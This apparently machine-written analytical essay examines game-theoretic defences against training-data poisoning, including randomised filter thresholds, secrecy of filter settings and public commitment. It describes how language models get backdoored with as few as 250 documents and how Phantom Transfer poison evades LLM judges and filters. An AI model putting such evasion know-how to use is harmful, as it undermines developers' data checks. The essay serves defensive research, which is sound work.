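The idea comes from arms control. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than time periods. He credits Maschler with the first analysis of public commitment in such games, in 1966. The inspector commits to a random device whose probabilities others can verify. The other side then obeys the rules until the inspections run out, and breaks them afterward.

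The same formulas can describe a team that can run only one thorough audit of its incoming data every two weeks. Suppose the attacker plans one attack and can see whether the audit has taken place. If the attack goes undetected, the team loses 1 and the attacker gains 1. If it is detected, the team loses 0.5 and the attacker loses 1. The team should audit in the first week with probability 1/3, and otherwise in the second. Without a commitment, its expected loss is 2/3. If it publicly commits to the same probabilities, its expected loss falls to 1/3, because the attacker never attacks in the first week and attacks in the second only if the team has already used its audit.

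The attacker also has to learn the probabilities, and may learn them imperfectly. According to Korzhyk and colleagues, economists questioned in the 1990s whether commitment has any value if the follower sees it imperfectly, but later work found that the leader keeps the advantage by committing to a mixed strategy.

Researchers have used public commitment in inspections, patrols and intrusion detection, but no one appears to have tested whether it deters data poisoning. The threats in Fu and colleagues' trimming game are similar, but they depend on repeated rounds instead of a binding promise.

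### Is poisoning expensive enough to deter?

The defender can deter an attack only if attacking a defended model costs the attacker more than it gains them. If the attack cost c_A is below the gain h, the attacker profits even when the defence always runs, so a commitment by the defender changes nothing.

Poisoning models trained on public web data seems to cost very little. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, for around $60. It also cites experiments in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of various sizes, up to 13 billion parameters. Better-designed attacks need more computing, but not a great deal. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), which studies how an attacker might select poison for a language model, reports about 76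 hours of computing on a graphics processor for one small benchmark.

*TARE* (2026) argues that filtering does little to change this. If a filter removes a share p of the poison, the attacker can submit 1/(1 − p) times as much. An attacker who needs 250 documents to pass would submit 2,500 against a filter that removes 90%, and 25,000 against one that removes 99%. In the game, the filter raises c_A but leaves the damage unchanged. If each document cost 10 cents to place, the 99% filter would raise the cost of an attack from $25 to $2,500, which might deter a prankster but not a well-funded group.

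This argument assumes that the filter catches each document independently of the others. If all the poison shares a feature that the filter recognises, extra copies don't help the attacker, and 25,000 similar documents are easier to notice than 250. Deterrence also looks more promising where an attacker needs something scarcer than web pages, such as compromised cars or accounts tied to verified identities.

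### When the defender does not know the attacker's goal

So far, the defender has known the attacker's gains and costs. According to *Game of Coding With an Unknown Adversary* (Akbarinodehi, Moradi and Maddah-Ali, 2025), a defender without this knowledge can prepare for the worst case, average over the possibilities, or learn from repeated rounds, as in the previous section.

Preparing for the worst case limits the loss whatever the attacker wants, but the defender can lose more than necessary. In the example, a defender who thinks the attacker cares only about causing losses will always run the defence, which caps the loss at 7. The real attacker would have to pay 6 to attack, so it doesn't, and the defender loses 3 when it could have lost only 2.

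To average over the possibilities, the defender can use a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The defender lists the possible types of attacker, gives each type t a probability β_t, and commits to the mix p that minimises

Σ β_t L(p, a_t(p))

where a_t(p) is type t's best response to p and L is the defender's loss. The attacker knows their own type, but the defender knows only the probabilities.

Suppose the cost of attacking is probably 6 but may be 5. An attacker whose cost is 5 stays away only if the defence runs at least 5/6 of the time. If it runs slightly more than 2/3 of the time, the defender loses about 2 against an attacker whose cost is 6 and 8 against one whose cost is 5. If it runs slightly more than 5/6 of the time, the defender loses about 2.5 against either. The higher rate therefore has a lower expected loss when the probability that the cost is 5 exceeds 1/12, or about 8%. When the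 defence runs only just often enough to deter, a small misjudgement of the attacker's cost can greatly increase the defender's loss, so running it somewhat more often is usually better.

A type can also stand for a goal, such as making the model output a particular label. In Li and colleagues' work on federated learning, a type combines an objective, an attack method and settings such as the backdoor's trigger. They suggest basing the probabilities on how often each known method has appeared. When the target label is unknown, their simulated attacker aims for whichever label is easiest to reach.

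The standard Bayesian solution fixes the defence in advance and ignores what the attacker's behaviour reveals about their type, so Li and colleagues also adjust the defence during training. But the frequencies of past attacks predict new attacks poorly, and the proof that their method converges assumes that the attacker and defender have strictly opposed interests. This assumption fits indiscriminate attacks better than backdoors that leave ordinary accuracy intact, where the attacker's goal is hardest to guess.

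There seems to be no Bayesian game of this kind for filters that remove training examples. Most applications are in other areas of security. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) considers a defender who must distinguish attacks from harmless data and assigns a probability to each type of attacker. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (2021) tests a related model on spam. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) uses a Bayesian Stackelberg game to detect attacks on groups of small power sources.

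*Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2016) tested what happens when a defender misjudges the probability of facing each type of attacker. The defender switches between system configurations and faces three types of hacker. Errors about two of the types made no difference, because their attacks stayed the same. Underestimating the number of unskilled "script kiddies" changed the defender's strategy substantially. Even so, the average loss from such errors was 0.06 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.88 for a defender who switched uniformly at random.

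### Attackers who make mistakes

The best public commitment in the example leaves the attacker almost indifferent, so it relies on the attacker noticing an expected loss of 0.02. Real attackers may not be so precise. In a quantal response model, the attacker chooses better options more often, but not always. The probability of choosing option j is

e^(λU_j) / Σ e^(λU_k)

where U_j is the attacker's expected gain from option j and the sum covers all the options. At λ = 0, the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows, the choice approaches a perfect best response.

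If the defence runs 67% of the time, an attacker with λ = 2 still attacks about half the time and the defender loses about 5, so the commitment achieves almost nothing. A defender who plans for this attacker should run the defence about 91% of the time. The attacker then attacks only 5% of the time, and the loss is just under 3. If the attacker turns out to be perfectly rational, the defender loses 2.7 instead of the 2 it would have lost at the 67% rate.

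*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a game where the defender assigns decoys at random to devices in a network, and the attacker sees the probabilities and picks a target. The standard Stackelberg solution makes several targets equally attractive to the attacker and assumes that the attacker will pick the one the defender prefers. In one game with 16 devices, five targets were tied. The predicted loss was 76.92, but quantal attackers spread their attacks over all five, and the actual loss was about 77.4. When the vulnerabilities were scored with an older system, nine targets were tied and the gap between predicted and actual loss grew to about 17 points.

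Planning for a quantal attacker gave better results in all 144 tested combinations of network, scoring system, assumed λ and true λ, but the gain was often tiny. With the newer scoring system, it averaged 0.19 points in the 16-device game, or about 0.25% of the loss. The paper's headline gains of 46% to 175% come from separate tests, each with its own payoff scale, and these percentages depend on where zero falls on the scale.

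More usefully, Rahman and colleagues found that the defender doesn't need the right model of the attacker's mistakes. They tested a single strategy, designed for λ = 2, against 18 attackers, many of whom followed other rules. It did better than the standard solution against 12 of them, about as well against two and slightly worse against four. Those four attackers usually or always chose a single best target, as the standard solution assumes.

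They recommend a λ between 2 and 10, based partly on experiments with people in physical security games. A defender with a data filter could not copy these values directly, because λ multiplies the attacker's payoffs and so depends on their units. If damage is measured in fractions instead of percentage points, λ has to be 100 times larger to describe the same attacker.

Port patrols have used quantal response, and *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024) applies it to both players in a game about protecting two sites. No one appears to have applied it to a data filter. It may also describe a poisoner's mistakes poorly, because the formula treats errors about different options as independent, while a poisoner who is wrong about the victim's model will misjudge many placements at once. For example, poison made for logistic regression barely affected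 Lu and colleagues' neural networks.

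## Is keeping the filter's settings secret a sound defence?

A poisoner who misjudges the filter does less harm, so the defender has a reason to keep the filter's settings secret. The defender could hide how the filter scores examples, the threshold (or the mix of thresholds), the random draw from that mix, and the clean reference data used to fit the filter.

### What can serve as a key?

Cryptographers have argued about secrecy for much longer. In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, requires a system to stay secure even if the enemy steals it. Petitcolas explains in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (2023) that security then depends only on the choice of key, and everything else is treated as public knowledge. Claude Shannon later restated the principle as "the enemy knows the system".

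Kerckhoffs's third rule is that keys should be easy to change. Petitcolas reads the two rules together as advice that any security system should have few secrets and be able to replace them easily, since each secret is a possible point of failure. A good key must also be hard to guess. Some of the filter's possible secrets meet these requirements better than others.

| Possible secret | Easy to replace? | Can the attacker do without it? |
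|---|---|---|
| Method | No | Often, because one attack can pass many filters |
| Threshold | Yes | Largely, because a near guess works almost as well |
| Mix of thresholds | Yes | In a zero-sum game, knowing it gains the attacker nothing |
| Draw | Yes, every time | No |
| Clean reference data | No, because people have to check new examples | Often, because similar data give similar results |

The evidence on hiding the method is mostly discouraging. One poison set got past all five of Koh and colleagues' filters, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' attacker knew nothing about the defence.

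Reference data are also a poor key, because an attacker can approximate them with similar data. Suppose the attacker doesn't have the defender's clean examples but can collect 10,000 similar ones. Their average will typically be off from the true class centre by no more than about 1% of an ordinary example's distance from that centre. This assumes that both sets come from the same source, which is more plausible for product reviews than for a company's internal mail. The defender still has to control who can alter the reference data, but this is just as important if the data are public.

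The randomly drawn filter setting comes closest to working like a cryptographic key. The defender can draw a new one for every training run, and learning it doesn't help the attacker once the poisoned data is in place.

### How much do the two sides disagree?

Steinhardt and colleagues consider secrecy poor practice and assume an attacker who knows the whole defence. One advantage of this assumption is that the resulting limit on damage also applies to less informed attackers, so it still holds if the filter's settings leak, unlike a limit that depends on secrecy.

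Ou and Samavi reply that in practice the attacker will not know the threshold in advance. Their defender draws the threshold at random, and this works even if the attacker knows the probabilities, so only the threshold drawn has to stay secret. They also accept that an attacker without access to the training data can prepare the poison on similar data, and in their tests of fixed thresholds they assume the attacker knows the whole defence. The two papers therefore agree about the attacker's knowledge of the method and differ only on whether the defender makes a random choice at the last moment.

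### The case for secrecy

Pavlovic (2011) defends secrecy more broadly in *Gaming security by obscurity*, pointing out that cryptographers long ago stopped assuming that attackers have unlimited computing power, but still assume that attackers will find any method of attack that exists. Real attackers have limited time and ingenuity. If it takes them a long time to work out how a system operates, obscurity gives the defender some protection, just as a hard computation does.

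Pavlovic also disputes the common view that the attacker has the easier job because the defender must guard every entrance. Once attackers are inside, they have to hide every sign that could give them away, because the defender needs to find only one. He compares this to the immune system, which identifies invaders by their chemical markers. A training filter is in the same position because it examines poison that has already entered the data set. An attacker who doesn't know which signs the filter looks for has to hide all of them, which should be harder than hiding one. The argument is reasonable, but Koh and colleagues' poison satisfied five filters at once and still did great damage.

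Besides keeping the settings secret, a defender can mislead the attacker. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) defines deception to include both causing a false belief and preventing a true one. It reviews 24 articles that model such defences as games and sorts the methods into six types. One type, moving target defence, repeatedly changes a system so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Redrawing the filter's threshold for each batch is an example. Another type uses decoys such as honeypots, which are fake systems set up to attract attackers.

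### What a false belief is worth

The two-by-two game gives a rough idea of how much a defender can gain by misleading the attacker. With the loose filter, the defender loses 10 points to far poison and 4 to near poison. With the tight filter, the defender loses 3 points to far poison and 7 to near poison.

Suppose the defender always uses the tight filter but keeps this secret. Let b be the attacker's estimate of the probability that the filter is tight. The attacker then expects to cause a loss of

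- 10(1 − b) + 3b = 10 − 7b with far poison
- 4(1 − b) + 7b = 4 + 3b with near poison

Far poison looks better to the attacker while b is below 0.6. The tight filter removes it, so the defender loses only the 3 points of clean data. Once b rises above 0.6, the attacker switches to near poison and the defender's loss increases to 7.

Keeping a tight filter secret adds no risk, because if the attacker isn't fooled, the loss is 7, the same as with a tight filter that everyone knows about. If the attacker is fooled with probability s, the expected loss is 7 − 4s, which is lower than the 5.8 from the best mix whenever s is above 30%. A defender facing careless attackers might therefore do better with a secretly tight filter than with a random one.

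However, nobody can measure s, and a thoughtful attacker will see the defender's reasoning. If a secretly tight filter is a good idea, the attacker should expect one, which makes near poison the better choice. The reverse bluff, secretly using the loose filter, is much more dangerous. The defender loses only 4 if the attacker believes the filter is tight, but 10 if the attacker guesses the truth.

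False beliefs also tend not to last. Suppose the attacker starts with b = 0.3 and tries far poison, which has no visible effect. Far poison fails like this 90% of the time against a tight filter and 30% of the time against a loose one, where it may fail for other reasons. By Bayes' rule, the first failure raises b to 0.56, still just low enough for the attacker to try far poison again. The second raises b to 0.79, and the attacker moves the poison in.

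### What if the draw leaks?

A random filter carries a risk that a secretly tight filter does not. As calculated earlier, the best mix, which uses the loose filter 40% of the time, loses 5.8 while the draw is hidden and 8.2 if the attacker learns it in time. The best fixed filter loses 7. With a probability q of a leak, the expected loss from the mix is

5.8(1 − q) + 8.2q = 5.8 + 2.4q

This is below 7 only if q is below one half. For any such q, the defender still does best by using the loose filter 40% of the time, and for any q above one half, the defender should always use the tight filter.

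More thresholds give the defender more room. The general rule is that the loss after a leak equals

Σ p_j W_j

where p_j is the probability of threshold j and W_j is the worst-case loss when the defender uses that threshold alone. A mix is therefore dangerous to leak only if it includes thresholds that would be bad fixed choices. In the earlier example with a third, medium filter, the worst-case losses are 7 for the tight filter, 7 for the medium one and 10 for the loose one. The table compares two mixes.

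| Mix | Loss if the draw is hidden | Loss if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Tight 33%, medium 27%, loose 40% | 5.27 | 8.2 |
| Tight 33%, medium 67% | 5.67 | 7 |

The second mix gives up 0.4 points but is never worse than the best fixed filter. It is the better choice if the probability of a leak exceeds 25%. The tie at 7 is a coincidence of the invented numbers, but a defender who worries about leaks can look for a mix whose thresholds would each be tolerable if used alone.

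A draw can leak in mundane ways. An employee might pass it on, or the software might write it to a log that too many people can read. Programmers often fix the seed of a random number generator so they can repeat a run exactly, and anyone who knows the seed and the code can compute the draw.

Drawing the filter's threshold only after the data set is closed offers better protection than any of these precautions, because the threshold can't leak until it is too late to add poison. A cryptographic key can't be protected this way, since it has to exist while messages are in transit. Delaying the draw is easy for a model that trains on batches and harder for one that learns from each example as it arrives.

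### Why a threshold makes a weak key

A fixed but secret threshold fails as a key mainly because it has so few useful values. A threshold set between 0% and 50% of the data in steps of half a percentage point has only 101 possible settings, equivalent to a key of fewer than seven bits. Modern ciphers commonly use 128-bit or 256-bit keys.

A filter's settings are also unlike a cipher's key because a nearly correct guess is still useful to an attacker. Someone who has 255 of the key's 256 bits right still can't read the message. An attacker who guesses 9% when the filter's threshold is 10% places the poison only slightly too far out, and can avoid this mistake by aiming a little closer in.

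Suppose damage is proportional to the poison's distance from the centre, and the filter's radius is equally likely to be anything between 9 and 10. The attacker does best to place the poison at 9, where it always survives and does at least 90% of the damage it could do if the attacker knew the radius. If the radius could be anything between 5 and 10, the attacker would do best to place the poison at 5, and might do only half that damage. Secrecy therefore helps when the attacker is very uncertain about the radius. But in practice the attacker can narrow the range, because thresholds tend to be round numbers such as 5% or 10%, and a defender can't use an extreme one without either letting in most poison or throwing away a lot of good data.

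Adding more secret settings increases the number of possibilities an attacker would have to guess among, but doesn't necessarily make the filter harder to attack. For example, a defender might compute the class centres from a secret subset of the clean data. There are a huge number of possible subsets, but with plenty of data nearly all of them give the same centres, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one was used. Choices that do change the filter, such as ignoring half of the features, are harder to predict but usually make it less effective.

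Some defences for models that are already trained have a similar problem. They randomly transform each input before classifying it, which is meant to disrupt an attacker's calculations. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* shows that most of these defences have too little randomness to withstand even standard attacks.

### Attackers who recovered the secret

The clearest tests of secret settings come from network security. In *KIDS*, Mrdovic and Drazenovic (2010) proposed an intrusion detector with a public method and a secret key, following Kerckhoffs's principle. The key determined how the detector split network traffic into words, so its model of normal traffic and its suspicion scores depended on the key. An attacker without the key supposedly couldn't predict which traffic would look normal.

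Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues (2015), in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System*, found that it was extremely simple for an attacker to recover the key by sending test traffic and observing the system's responses. Their attacks covered two settings and needed only a small number of queries in each.

The results for another detector, Anagram, were worse. It used a secret random mask to decide how to process each packet. *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) reported that an attacker could recover the mask after interacting with the system for a short time, and that knowing the mask made evasion easier than if Anagram had used no randomisation. Likewise, in the leak calculation, a random filter whose draw leaks does worse than a good fixed one. The paper also proposed a simple countermeasure, so the result is a warning about this form of randomisation and doesn't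 rule out others.

Both detectors examined live traffic and reacted to each attempt, whereas an attacker may learn nothing from a training filter for months. With immediate feedback, though, an attacker would find a secret threshold even faster than these keys. Each test shows whether the threshold is above or below some point, so seven accurate results are enough to identify one of 101 settings.

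### One training run or many

Whether secrecy works therefore depends a great deal on the feedback attackers get. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser may well fall in the first time, but anyone who survives will walk around it afterwards and can tell others where it is. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) concludes that hiding a defence tends to work well in military settings and poorly for firewalls, mass-market software and similar systems, which attackers can probe repeatedly with little effort.

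If a model trains only once on a fixed data set, the attacker has to place the poison without having seen the filter work, and gets no second attempt. Ou and Samavi's claim about unforeseeable thresholds is most convincing in this case. But if the developer later trains a successor with the same filter, the attacker can learn from how the old model turned out.

When data collection continues, each round gives the attacker some information, as in Fu and colleagues' trimming game. Swire suggests that the owner of a pit can fill it in and dig others at unpredictable places between attacks, so that even a perfect map is useless. A filter can do the same by drawing its settings at random again for each batch. The attacker can still learn the probabilities of the settings from many past draws, but in a zero-sum game those probabilities are safe to reveal.

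Swire also distinguishes pits from hidden cameras. An intruder who falls into a pit discovers it, while a camera can record many intruders without any of them noticing. A mail server that returns rejected messages to their senders is like the pit. A training filter that silently leaves out suspicious examples is more like the camera, since the contributor sees the same confirmation either way. The attacker then has to infer the filter's behaviour from the retrained model, which is slow and unreliable. But honest contributors whose data the filter discards never find out either, so they can't object.

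Even an imperfect secret may delay attacks. The best evidence on this concerns software flaws, which researchers can either announce to everyone at once or report to the vendor first. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, and found that announcing a flaw to everyone made attacks spread faster and raised the risk of a first attack. According to a summary published by LSE, the total number of attacks was about the same either way. Attacks started and ended sooner after a full announcement.

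Software flaws are only loosely comparable to filters. Attacks on a software flaw presumably end when enough people have installed the patch. A defender can change a leaked threshold in minutes, so the delay from secrecy is useful if the defender spends it preparing a better filter. If the method itself is weak and the defender has no alternative, secrecy only postpones the damage.

### Random filters and persistent attackers

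In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) make a different case against hidden draws. They studied defences that add random noise when a trained model classifies an image. If such a model classifies an attacked image correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability p^N. For p = 0.95 and N = 20, this is only 36%, so an attacker who submits the same image 20 times will probably succeed at least once. A model without randomness gives the same answer every time, so repetition achieves nothing. Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in.

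The problem also affects training filters when the attacker needs only one success. In the two-by-two game, the mix lets far poison through 40% of the time. If the attacker submits it every week for five weeks, it gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The mix therefore gives little protection against an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor and use it once, whereas the tight filter, used every week, would stop far poison every time. This makes no difference if the attacker wants to raise the model's error week after week, because only the average loss matters then.

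Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness was the reason these defences worked. They made three of them predictable by using the same noise for every image. Two were about as robust as before. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then uses another model to clean it. It classified 88% of attacked images correctly with random noise, but only 67% with a single fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83%, and alternating among three worked as well as full randomness. They reasonably conclude that most of the protection comes from the cleaning step, although the 21-point drop suggests that some variation helped.

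Random thresholds can still help. The improvement from 7 to 5.8 in the two-by-two game comes from the attacker's uncertainty, and no fixed choice between the two filters can match it. But a defence that behaves differently each time can look strong because it was poorly tested. Earlier researchers credited random image transformations with stopping attacks, until others included the same transformations in their attacks and broke the defence.

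This difficulty is manageable if the filter has only a few thresholds and the tester knows the mix. The tester can try each attack against each threshold and average the results, weighted by the published probabilities. If the defender also keeps the mix or the method secret, outside testers can only submit data and see what happens, and a real attacker may be willing to do that for much longer than they are.

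### Poison that no filter recognises

All of this assumes that some available filter can stop the poison if the attacker misjudges it. That assumption fails for Phantom Transfer, the February 2026 attack by Draganov and colleagues. The attack gave language models a hidden favourable attitude towards a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, through training examples that looked like ordinary short answers to unrelated questions.

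None of the word-frequency filters or language-model judges caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the rate at which the same kinds of filter wrongly flagged clean data. This was true even of a judge that received a full description of the attack and its target. The filters did catch every poisoned example in several older attacks. In another defence, a model rewrote every answer, which often weakened the effect without removing it. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison stopped the attack for one of four subjects.

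Hiding the filter's settings from this attacker would have achieved almost nothing. Secrecy helps by making the attacker choose the wrong poison for the filter in use, but here the same poison got past nearly every filter. The attacker had also screened the poison with strict filters before releasing it, which didn't require knowing the defender's settings.

The result has limits. In most of the experiments, every example in the fine-tuning set was poisoned. The attack weakened as that share fell, so it would be harder for an attacker who controls only a small part of a large data set. Draganov and colleagues didn't test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern, and one of the 11 defences was a control that removed 10% of the data at random. Questioning the finished model directly raised suspicions in every test of the basic attack and in 30% of tests of a clean model, but it worked much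 less well when the attitude appeared only after a trigger.

### What do developers disclose?

The filters used for public web data sets are often open to inspection, but the companies that build leading models reveal less about theirs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they make public. Three of the indicators cover data processing before training, including filtering. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about.

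Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that its new indicators set a stricter standard for what counts as disclosure, which may explain part of the fall. The differences between companies are more informative. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both let anyone download their models, so a company can publish a model and still say little about how it was made.

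The index measures disclosure in general and doesn't show why companies stay silent about filtering. Fear of poisoning may be one reason, but competition and copyright are others, since describing a filter in detail can reveal where the data came from. Swire argues that companies with market power tend to hide more about their systems than is good for society, so a company's preference for secrecy is weak evidence that secrecy makes its models safer.

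Secrecy clearly hinders outside testing, whatever protection it provides. Researchers can't attack a copy of a filter they know nothing about, so they can't find its weaknesses before a poisoner does. Other developers can't adopt a good filter or avoid a bad one. Swire's conditions for disclosure to help security include enabling outside testing, informing other defenders, and giving attackers little help. The last condition seems to hold fairly often for a filter's method, because poison designed without knowledge of the filter has worked well.

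A developer could publish the method and the mix, keep each draw secret until the batch is closed, and release it afterwards. Outsiders could then test the filter properly. With enough past draws, they could also check that the developer was following the announced mix. A defender who wants to deter attacks by public commitment has to demonstrate this in any case. If the details would expose trade secrets, the developer could give selected testers confidential access, but everyone else would have to trust the testers' results.
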